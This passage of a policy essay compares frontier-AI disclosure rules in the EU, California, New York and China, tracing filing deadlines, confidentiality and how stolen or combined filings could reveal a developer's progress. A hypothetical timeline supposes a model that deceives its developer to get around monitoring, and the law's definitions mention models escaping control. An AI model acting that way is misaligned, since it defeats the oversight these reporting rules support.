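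California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework on its website explaining, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures the weights of unreleased models, and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

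The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Such a change may hint at an unreleased model. If a developer adds a new tier for models that can automate biological research, one likely explanation is that a model in development is close to having that capability. Another is that the company's lawyers wanted clearer wording, and the published reasons may not be enough for an observer to tell which is right.

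The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps their framework required. A company can put this information in the model card or system card, the technical description that developers usually publish with a new model.

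The release date is the only date on the list, and anyone can learn it from the launch. The summary of results is more informative because it may show whether the model is above or below one of the developer's own thresholds, and so roughly reveal how capable it is.

"Deploy" means to make a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes launching it to a few selected customers or publicly releasing its weights. It excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can test with outside experts for months before any report is due. Each company also explains in its own framework when it considers a model substantially modified, so counting reports is not a reliable way to compare two companies' progress.

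California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models, which may include models the public has never seen. This internal-use summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. It does not have to include the models' names, compute, test scores or the date on which staff began to use them, and the law does not specify what a developer should file if it made no assessment during the period. A cautious lawyer could probably meet the requirement in a few general paragraphs, but it would be hard to describe the risks of a much stronger internal model honestly without indicating that one exists.

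Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. On the reporting form, they give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. They answer the last item yes or no, and a yes shows that the company was using the model itself but not whether it had already released it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

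California's definition of a critical incident is narrower than the EU's in that it covers theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the company might have to notify the EU within five days but not have to file an incident report in California.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, also requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report from 1 January 2027. The report must combine and anonymise information about the incidents the office has reviewed. Because there are only a handful of large developers, removing a developer's name may not do much to hide its identity, though the office must also leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret.

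SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. It does not cover claims about how far ahead the company is.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

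The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's thresholds, its transparency report and most of its framework almost word for word, so one system card can satisfy both states. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A company will probably publish one framework that meets the stricter wording, giving observers slightly more detail than California requires.

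New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, whichever comes first. California requires them to report one within 15 days of discovering it.

Developers send the internal-use summaries to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The act requires a summary every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas California lets developers set another schedule themselves. The department currently wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A summary for January to March would be due by 30 April, when its oldest information could be almost four months old. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that large developers consider negotiating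 a schedule with fewer summaries. This would give the office less precise dates.

New York, unlike California, also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement about itself before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent or has owned that much in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50 per cent. The developer must renew the statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when any of the information materially changes. A new 5 per cent owner may bring new money for chips, so these statements are more relevant to the resource lead than to any model.

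The New York office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. An entry could reveal a lot about a newcomer, though nothing new about a company already known to train the largest models. Suppose a car maker with revenue above $500 million and no earlier large model appears on the list in May 2027. To count as a frontier developer, it must have at least started training a model with the intention of using 10²⁶ operations, so readers would learn of the training before the car maker announced anything. This inference works only once per company, and it fails if the car maker trains its model outside New York and files only when it is ready to sell there.

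Registration has begun in New York. The Paypers' November news report *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use the state's new portal by 1 January 2027. New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced models independently. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act will not change this for unreleased models. That seems right about the centre, but the internal-use summaries do give the supervising office some information about unreleased models.

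New York may require more disclosure later, because the amendments let the office consider further reporting or publication requirements. California gave its agency no comparably broad power to make rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm also thinks both laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

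Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also begins to take effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028 it will require developers to have an independent audit every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An observer who collects disclosures from California and New York would presumably collect the Illinois documents too.

### China

Two Chinese procedures produce public lists. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to register algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Rules on synthetic media extended this duty to software that generates text, images, audio and video. A company must register within ten working days of starting the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then publishes an entry with the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, the main use and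 a registration number.

The second procedure comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Before offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. The published list of approved services gives the province, the name of the model or service, the company and the filing date. The Interim Measures do not apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the mainland public, so purely internal models do not appear on the list.

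The lists therefore show that a company was cleared to offer a named service by a certain date, but not how capable the model is or when its training ended. The first list of generative services, published in April 2024, named Baidu's chatbot as Ernie Bot, without a version number. An observer could not tell from that entry which generation of model Baidu was running, and the list might not change if Baidu switched to an improved model under the same brand.

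### The items side by side

The table shows when each item is due, what it contains, and whether it concerns released or unreleased models.

| Regime and status | Item | When it is due | Main content | Models concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: in force, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Notification | Within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that the model will | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Often unreleased |
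| EU | Technical documentation | On request | Architecture, parameters, compute, training time | Released |
| EU | Training-data summary (public) | At release | Data sources, size range, last month of collection | Released |
| EU, Code of Practice | Safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and two weeks before release | Risk tiers, safeguards, forecast of the next tier | Both |
| EU, Code of Practice | Model report | At release | Capabilities, risks, safeguards, outside evaluation | Released |
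| EU | Serious-incident report | Two to 15 days | Events, causes, corrective measures | Mainly released |
| EU | List of models with systemic risk (public) | No fixed date | Names of models | Depends on when the Commission adds them |
| California: in force since January 2026 | Framework (public) | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Thresholds, security, management of internal use | Both |
| California | Transparency report (public) | At deployment | Release date, uses, summary of risk results | Released |
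| California | Internal-use summary | Every three months | Summary of any risk assessments | Both |
| California | Critical-incident report | 15 days | Date, reasons, description, internal use or not | Both |
| New York: in force from 1 January 2027 | Framework and transparency report (public) | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework | Both; released |
| New York | Internal-use summary | Within 30 days of the quarter's end | As in California | Both |
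| New York | Critical-incident report | 72 hours | As in California | Both |
| New York | Disclosure statement | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state; renewal every two years | Names, addresses, owners | None: about the company |
| New York | List of large developers (public) | After they file | Names of companies | None directly |
| China: in force since 2022 | Algorithm registration (public entry) | Ten working days after launch | Product, company, purpose | Released |
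| China: in force since 2023 | Generative-AI filing (public entry) | Before public launch | Service, company, province, date | At or near release |

### What developers do not have to publish

None of the four regimes requires developers to publish a model's exact training compute. The EU can obtain the figure through the technical documentation, but the public training-data summary does not include it. California and New York do not require it in transparency reports, and it is not on the Chinese lists. The thresholds give only a rough minimum. If SB 53 requires a company to file a transparency report for a model, training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but the total could be 1.1 × 10²⁶ or 50 times as much. Even that minimum is uncertain for an individual model, because companies also voluntarily publish system cards for smaller models.

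The regimes do not require developers to publish the dates when a training run ended, when the model first reached a given capability, or when staff began to use it. An observer needs those dates to estimate an internal lead.

Another Californian law, AB 2013, comes close to revealing when training began. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data, including the dates when they first used the datasets during development. For a new dataset, a full answer would indicate when work on the model was under way. However, developers reuse data from earlier models, so the dates may be years too early, and a high-level summary can be vague.

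### Which developers report to more than one authority

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell in Europe, train models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and have revenue well above $500 million, counting affiliates. They owe reports to Brussels and California, and from January 2027 to New York. Meta owes reports to the same authorities if its largest models pass the American threshold, although its reports to Brussels need not follow the Code. These companies do not offer their models to the mainland Chinese public, so they file nothing about them in Beijing. The possible combinations of an American developer's reports therefore involve three authorities.

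Chinese developers register in China and may also have to file reports abroad. The AI Act applies to any model on the European market, wherever its developer is based. New York's act covers frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" wholly or partly in the state, and California's SB 53 defines a developer without mentioning nationality. Alibaba and Tencent easily exceed the revenue threshold. A smaller laboratory may fall below it, and would then have to file only the basic transparency report and incident reports in the American states.

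Whether a Chinese model passes the compute thresholds is harder to establish. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion parameters at a time. The estimate is then

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek V3's training compute is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the one in California and New York. A successor with ten times the compute would fall under the European rules but not the two states' rules. V3 is an old model, so this calculation shows how the thresholds work but not where DeepSeek stands today.

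California and New York both count publishing a model's weights as deployment, so a Chinese company that lets anyone download a large enough model would owe a transparency report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the act as excluding companies that only use, license or host other developers' models. Under that reading, American firms that host the Chinese model for customers would not owe a report. It is less clear how New York would collect a penalty from a company in Hangzhou with no office or money in the United States.

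The disclosures currently reveal more about American developers than Chinese ones. Several American developers answer the same questions at roughly the same times, and an observer in China can study their answers. An American observer can look up Chinese products and their filing dates, but learns more only if a Chinese developer crosses a threshold in a foreign law and complies.

### One model from training to release

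A hypothetical large American developer has already registered in New York and signed the European Code. It sells in Europe but not in China. On 15 February 2027 it reserves chips for a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The run lasts 120 days at a constant speed, from 1 March to 29 June. Staff start using the model on 10 July, and customers can buy it from 15 November. For simplicity, we assume that the developer files its Californian summaries on the same dates as its New York ones.

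- **1 March 2027.** The notification to the European Commission is due, two weeks after the developer learned that the run would pass 10²⁵ operations. If the developer counted from the moment the model actually passed the threshold, six days into training, it would have until 21 March.
- **29 March.** A company new to the Code would have to settle its safety framework by now, four weeks after notifying. This developer already has one and only has to keep it current.
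- **30 April.** The run passes 10²⁶ operations, but this triggers no report in California or New York, because the company is already a frontier developer. The internal-use summaries for January to March are due on the same day and concern older models.
- **30 July.** The summaries for April to June are due. Staff have been using the new model for 20 days, but they started after the quarter ended, so the summaries need not mention it.
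- **16 September.** On 13 September the developer discovers that the model deceived it in order to get around its monitoring, outside any test, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. New York must have a report within 72 hours.
- **28 September.** California's 15 days for reporting the same incident run out. The EU requires no report unless the incident also caused one of the harms on its own list.
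- **1 October.** The developer added a new capability threshold to its framework on 1 September, so it must publish the change and its reasons by today. An outside reader may take this as the first public hint of the model.
- **30 October.** The summaries for July to September are due. They are the first that should cover internal use of the new model, 112 days after that use began and 16 days before release.
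- **15 November.** The model goes on sale. The developer publishes one system card for California and New York and a training-data summary for the EU, and sends the AI Office its model report.
- **29 November.** If a Chinese company had launched a comparable service in China on 15 November, its algorithm registration would be due now, ten working days later. Its generative-AI filing would have come before the launch.
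- **6 December.** If the AI Office accepted an interim model report in November, the full version is due, 15 business days after release.
- **30 January 2028.** The summaries for October to December are due. The period they cover includes the model's last six weeks as an unreleased system and its first six on the market.

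## Who can read the filings

An observer can combine only the disclosure items it can obtain, and most items about unreleased models are confidential. A rival company can lawfully read only the published items. Confidential filings go to a receiving office, which may share some of them with other authorities. An intelligence service might get a copy from any of these bodies or steal one.

### Published items and what stays inside the company

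The public can read the American frameworks and transparency reports, the European training-data summaries, and the lists of names that the European Commission, New York and China put online. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, an earlier note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts California's public reports on new models with the reports that developers send to EU regulators. A rival who wants to know how a developer judged a new model's risks reads the Californian summary, because the fuller European report is confidential.

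In California and New York, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The description itself can reveal information. If a developer cites trade secrets to justify a redaction in its section on automated research, a rival learns that the section contained something worth hiding.

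The company keeps the unredacted texts and the full risk assessments, sending the two states only summaries of the assessments. It also keeps the technical documentation the EU requires, which it hands over only if a regulator asks. An observer who collected every routine filing would therefore still lack the records most likely to contain exact dates and compute figures.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let rivals read developers' risk assessments of internally used models. The bill was changed to remove these assessments from public disclosure, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Developers now send the state confidential summaries instead.

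### What California and New York may pass on

The California Legislature exempted internal-use summaries and critical-incident reports from the Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. It said they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident, and did not mention competition between developers. Because the exemptions cover whole categories of document, California does not have to argue, as the CIA did in *Sims*, that a particular fact, harmless on its own, would reveal something sensitive when combined with others.

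The same exemption covers reports from employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. SB 53 protects these employees if they tell the state Attorney General or a federal authority that their company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. An employee could name an unreleased model and say when staff began to use it, details that the company's own summary can leave out.

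California limits access to the internal-use summaries most strictly. The Office of Emergency Services must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The clause allowing this leaves out the summaries, so they should stay in the office.

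New York's rules are looser. S. 8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires "reasonable" precautions and limits access to staff "authorized to know" the information. The supervising office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), may forward both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". It may, but need not, consider the risk to trade secrets when it does so.

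The act does not define "governmental entities". The term could include a federal intelligence agency and, read literally, a foreign regulator, though the legislature probably had American agencies in mind. The act also does not restrict what the recipient does with the document. It exempts forwarded copies from New York's records law, but a state cannot exempt a federal agency's copy from the federal Freedom of Information Act. To withhold its copy, the agency would have to use a federal exemption, most likely the one for confidential business information.

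A developer will probably send both states nearly the same summary, so California's stricter rule will protect little once New York's act takes effect. A federal agency that cannot get the summary from California can ask New York for it.

New York's exemption for the summaries also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. In California's law the duty is in the section that corresponds to 1421, so New York's drafters probably copied the exemption without updating the section number. A court would probably apply the exemption as they intended, but a requester could argue that it doesn't cover the summaries.

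The New York Attorney General is the most likely recipient, because the act directs DIGIT to consider forwarding filings there. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new unit that will enforce the act and help investigators elsewhere in the Attorney General's office. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the state's information technology office and its homeland security division are helping to implement the act, but that does not mean their staff can read the filings.

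Federal agencies may eventually receive incident reports directly. California and New York may each accept a federal reporting scheme in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose the federal scheme would no longer report incidents to California, but would send New York copies of its federal reports. One federal agency could then hold the incident reports of every developer that made this choice.

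### Brussels and Beijing

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require deletion, so several years of summaries could accumulate in each state office.

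The Commission and the member states may still share the information they receive. Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and Article 78 binds them too. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

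A rival could try to obtain the filings through the EU's rules on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001. Any company with a registered office in a member state may request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from others, so an American developer could apply through an Irish subsidiary. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine another company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must consult the company that wrote the document unless it is already clear whether the document should be released.

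But if the exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. To withhold a harmless-looking page, a developer would have to show how that page could hurt it, perhaps by making the mosaic argument. Developers do not have to show this under the American states' blanket exemptions.

A refusal of access might also reveal information. The regulation requires a public register that lists documents and the date the Commission received each one, though an entry must not undermine the interests that the exceptions protect. The date is the valuable part of an Article 52 notification of a training run. If the Commission registered a notification, or named it in a letter refusing access, a rival could learn the date without seeing the filing. The Commission could avoid this by also treating the existence of a notification as confidential.

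In China, the regulator's public lists omit most of what companies submit. The Interim Measures for generative AI require officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but that is little protection against the Chinese state. The Ministry of Public Security was one of the seven bodies that issued the measures, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. A Chinese intelligence service can presumably read any filing it wants, although the filings contain little about American developers.

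| Item | Who receives it | Who else may lawfully read it |
|---|---|---|
| American frameworks and transparency reports; EU training-data summary; public lists | Everyone | Everyone |
| California: internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Only staff with a specific need to know |
| California: critical-incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
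| New York: internal-use summary and critical-incident report | DIGIT | Other governmental entities |
| EU: notification, safety framework, model report | AI Office | National authorities, appointed experts, some foreign regulators |
| EU: serious-incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Appointed experts, some foreign regulators |
| China: files behind the public entries | Cyberspace Administration of China | Other state bodies |
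| Unredacted texts, full risk assessments | Nobody outside the developer | Nobody, unless an authority demands them |

### What each observer can reach

In the first section's example, a quarterly summary and a yes-or-no answer together narrowed the start of internal use to within half a month. Both came from confidential filings, so a rival company could not read them and would know only the launch date. DIGIT could combine them without help from any other authority, because it receives both the summaries and the incident reports.

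The difference is just as large for the hypothetical model that began training on 1 March 2027 and went on sale on 15 November. A rival company that reads only published items gets its first hint on 1 October, when the developer explains a change to its framework. DIGIT, and any agency to which it forwards the incident report, could know by 16 September that a model the developer uses internally has deceived the developer. A thief with access to the Commission's files could learn of the training run in March, seven months before the rival.

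An intelligence service needs to know when each of two developers reached a given capability, and its own government can often supply one of the dates. Chinese officials can ask a Chinese company, and the American government may receive American developers' filings from New York. The service then has to find the foreign developer's date. An American service would look for it in Chinese companies or in the Cyberspace Administration of China. A Chinese service can try the American developer or the authorities in California, New York or the European Union.

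Allies could supply some of the missing information. A federal agency that received a summary from New York might show it to a British or Japanese counterpart, since the RAISE Act does not restrict onward sharing. Sharing from the EU is more limited, because Article 78 provides for exchange with foreign regulators but not with foreign intelligence services. A member state's intelligence service could still try to recruit someone at the Commission.

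An official can also carry information out lawfully, without copying anything, by taking a job at an AI company. These companies hire people who understand regulation, and someone who has read four developers' summaries for two years would be useful to any of them. A confidentiality duty may forbid the official to repeat what was in the filings, but it is hard to stop that knowledge from influencing their advice.

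### The theft from EDGAR

In one well-documented case, thieves took confidential company information from a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American companies file their financial reports with the SEC through an online system called EDGAR. In January 2019 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, of breaking into EDGAR in 2016 and passing what he found to traders.

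EDGAR let companies submit a test filing to check that the system would process the real one correctly. Some companies put their actual, unannounced results in the test. According to the SEC, Ieremenko got around the login controls and copied these files, and the traders bought or sold shares before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, making at least $4.1 million.

In one instance, prosecutors said, a company uploaded a test filing at 3.32 p.m. and the hackers copied it six minutes later. A trader then bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before it announced its results at 4.02 p.m., and sold them over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000.

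The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 and repaired the flaw, but learned only in August 2017 that traders might have profited from it. A regulator that discovers a break-in may therefore not know for months what the thieves took or how they used it. Investigators could eventually uncover this theft by looking for suspicious trades, but an intelligence service that used stolen filings to estimate an AI lead would leave no such evidence.

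The EDGAR hack is weaker evidence that stolen AI filings would be useful. The thieves took exact earnings figures, which anyone could trade on within minutes. An internal-use summary may be vague, and a reader has to combine it with other information to estimate a developer's lead. The cases would be more alike if developers told the regulator more than the law requires, as the companies did when they put real results in test filings.

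In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, told Congress about a more recent theft, in which intruders read the emails of its executives and employees. Some contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances that the banks would never have published. As far as the public record shows, nobody has used it to compare those banks, so this case too is evidence of access but not of a completed mosaic.

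### How secure the receiving offices are

There is little public evidence about the offices that receive AI filings, and much of it comes from the offices themselves. California takes both incident reports and internal-use summaries through one portal. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page describes the portal as secure but doesn't explain how it protects the filings. New York's portal opened on 10 November 2026, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) also describes DIGIT as receiving reports through a secure portal.

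The California Cybersecurity Integration Center has experience in cybersecurity, but part of its job is to share information. California's Government Code makes the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard members of the centre, and requires it to share cyber threat information it receives from private companies and other sources. Membership does not entitle those agencies to read an internal-use summary, and the need-to-know rule should keep it from them. An incident report about a model that carried out a cyberattack is a harder case, because it might also count as threat information that the centre must share. The centre undertakes to preserve business confidentiality when it shares information.

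DIGIT is newer. WRFA reported in September 2026 that Governor Hochul had just named its first full-time employee, with more due in the following weeks and months. Department of Financial Services staff who know cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act. Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. That experience is relevant, but the SEC was also regulating companies' security when it failed to protect its own files.

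### Whether a thief would bother with the regulator

A sensible objection is that a spy would attack the developer directly, since its systems contain the exact dates, the test results and the model itself, while the regulator has a summary written by lawyers. An intelligence service that has already broken into the company would learn almost nothing more from the copy in a state office.

But not every attempt on a developer succeeds, and each office that holds a copy gives the service another chance. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a given developer and a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each of the two state offices, and that the attempts are independent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the extra copies could matter. The chance of getting at least something about that developer rises from 20 per cent to

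1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 35 per cent.

A regulator is also an attractive target because several developers report to it. With the same numbers, a service that tried to break into two American developers to compare them would get into both 4 per cent of the time. It would get into at least one of the state offices 19 per cent of the time, and either office would have both developers' summaries. With four developers, the chance of breaking into all of them falls to 0.16 per cent, but the chance of getting their summaries from a state office stays at 19 per cent.

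Ieremenko's history suggests that thieves do reason like this. According to the SEC, before he hacked EDGAR he had broken into the newswire services that companies use to release their results. In both schemes he could collect many companies' announcements from one place instead of attacking each company separately.

The advantage of targeting regulators is smaller for a Chinese intelligence service that already knows a Chinese developer's date and needs only one American developer's. It would have a 20 per cent chance of getting that date from the company and a 19 per cent chance of getting it from the state offices, and it would learn much more from the company. Attempts are also not independent in practice, because a service skilled enough to break into one laboratory has a better chance at the next. Regulators' copies therefore matter most to an observer who wants to compare several foreign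 developers and needs only coarse information about each.

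## How combining coarse disclosures narrows an estimate

An observer with two coarse filings about the same event can sometimes date it to within about two weeks, even if each filing alone gives a range of at least a month. The observer lists the dates that each filing allows and keeps those that appear on every list. How well this works depends on where the ranges overlap, whether the filings really concern one event, whether one was copied from another, and how often filings are wrong. The examples that follow use invented dates and probabilities.

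### Overlapping ranges

Suppose a developer revises its safety framework because an internal model has come close to one of the framework's risk thresholds. Its filing for the first quarter mentions the revision, so the revision happened between 1 January and 31 March. The developer publishes the change on 15 April under a rule that requires publication within 30 days, so the revision happened between 16 March and 15 April. An observer with both documents can narrow the date to the 16 days from 16 to 31 March, compared with 90 days from the filing alone and 31 from the notice alone.

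If the notice had appeared on 10 March, its range would have run from 8 February to 10 March. That range lies inside the quarter, so the quarterly filing would not have narrowed it. The combined range always runs from the latest start date to the earliest end date, so at most two filings determine it, however many the observer has collected.

Combining filings whose date ranges fall at random narrows an estimate slowly. If each of *n* filings gives a range of width *w*, and the true date is equally likely to lie anywhere inside each one, the average overlap is 2*w*/(*n* + 1). With 30-day ranges, two filings leave 20 days on average and three leave 15, but it takes nine to reach six days. Summaries that California and New York receive for the same calendar quarter have identical ranges, so combining them does not narrow the estimate. If the developer's California reporting periods began half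 a quarter later than its New York ones, the overlap between two summaries would be about 45 days.

The ranges are also reliable only if the developer met its deadlines. If it published the change late, the observer gets the wrong range and won't know unless the two ranges fail to overlap. If a developer always publishes on the last permitted day, anyone who has noticed the habit can count back 30 days to get the exact date.

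An average can also reveal a date. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to the models that do sensitive work such as AI research, averaged over the month before publication. Suppose the share is 10 per cent until staff switch to a new model, then 40 per cent, and the average for a 30-day month is 20 per cent. The share must have been 10 per cent for 20 days and 40 per cent for ten, so staff switched after day 20. In practice the share would probably rise gradually, which would make the date less certain.

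None of the four regimes requires that figure. Charnock and colleagues warn that details about computing and model families could alert competitors to a new training run well before release, so they propose giving the more sensitive details only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. They also suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under that schedule, a report that arrived before the 90 days were up would show that the developer had a new model.

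### Whether the filings concern the same event

Suppose the quarterly filing was about staff starting to use the model on 20 February, while the notice was about a framework revision on 20 March. The two ranges still overlap in the second half of March, so an observer who combined them would date the start of internal use between three and six weeks too late. An overlap therefore does not prove that two filings describe the same event. If the ranges do not overlap, either the filings describe different events or at least one of them is wrong.

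Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, studied the effect of combining coarse disclosures of personal records. In their example, two hospitals in one city each publish patient data without names and with only rough ages and postcodes. An employer knows that Alice is 28, where she lives, and that she visited both hospitals. Alice's details match four records at one hospital and six at the other, but AIDS is the only illness that appears in both groups. The employer can therefore infer her diagnosis, even though neither hospital revealed it on its own or knew what the other would publish.

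They tested the attack on two census databases. From each they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people, and blurred each sample separately so that everyone was in a group of at least five people with the same published details. They then compared the occupations listed for each shared person's two groups. This revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the shared people in one database and about 60 per cent in the other. It narrowed the list to four occupations or fewer for more than 60 per cent of them in the first database and about 95 per cent in the second. Adding a third and fourth sample exposed many more people when the groups were small, but made little difference when they were large.

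These results assume that the attacker always finds the right group. Ganta and colleagues tested a simple way of finding it for one of the blurring methods, and it worked about 70 per cent of the time. An observer of AI companies can identify the right developer more easily, because a filing carries the developer's name. Finding the right model is harder, because an internal-use summary need not name any model and a company may be using several.

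AI filings do resemble the blurred census samples in another way, since both are coarse but supposed to be true. Ganta and colleagues thought such data was especially vulnerable because it contains exact information about each group. A true date range permanently rules out every date outside it.

### Copies and errors

Suppose a milestone is equally likely to fall at any time in a given year. One disclosure shows which half of the year it fell in, another whether the quarter was odd- or even-numbered, and a third whether it came in the first or second half of the quarter. Together they narrow the range from 12 months to six, then three, then one and a half, because each disclosure adds information that the others lack. If the developer instead copies one sentence from its system card into three filings, and that sentence shows only that the milestone fell in the first half of the year, the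 range remains six months.

Suppose that each of the three items is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three are right is then 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Without any filings, a range of one and a half months chosen at random would have only a 12.5 per cent chance of containing the date.

| Items | Range if independent | Chance that it holds the date | Range if copied | Chance that it holds the date |
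|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 90% | 6 months | 90% |
| 2 | 3 months | 81% | 6 months | 90% |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 73% | 6 months | 90% |
| 7 | under 3 days | 48% | 6 months | 90% |

After seven independent items, the observer has a range of less than three days that is more likely wrong than right. The size of the error depends on which item is wrong. A mistake about early or late in the quarter moves the date by about six weeks, while a mistake about the half of the year moves it by six months. The odds fall further if the items may not all concern the same model. If there is only an 80 per cent chance that three items do, and an unrelated set is no better than a random guess, the chance that the three-item estimate is right falls from 73 per cent to about 61 per cent.

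An observer can also use extra filings to check an answer instead of narrowing it. If three independent sources each answer the same yes-or-no question and each is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. If the observer began with no view either way and all three agree, it can be 99.9 per cent sure. But if the three are copies of one answer, the observer can be only 90 per cent sure, because any mistake in that answer appears in all three, and an observer who takes them for separate sources will be far too confident.

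Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, describes a program that estimates what an organisation's public documents reveal and counts republished versions of one announcement as a single source. Duplicates are probably harder to detect when the same lawyers have reworded a filing for three authorities.

Most filings will lie somewhere between copies and independent sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed such cases in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. Take *n* estimates with errors of the same typical size, where the correlation between any two errors is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Their average is as accurate as the average of

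*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.5, three filings are worth one and a half, and no number of filings is ever worth more than two. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, took up the case nearest to these filings, in which sources depend on each other because they share some of their information. A developer's reports to Sacramento, Albany and Brussels presumably all start from the same internal risk assessment, so counting them as three sources would be a mistake.

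### From a date to a lead

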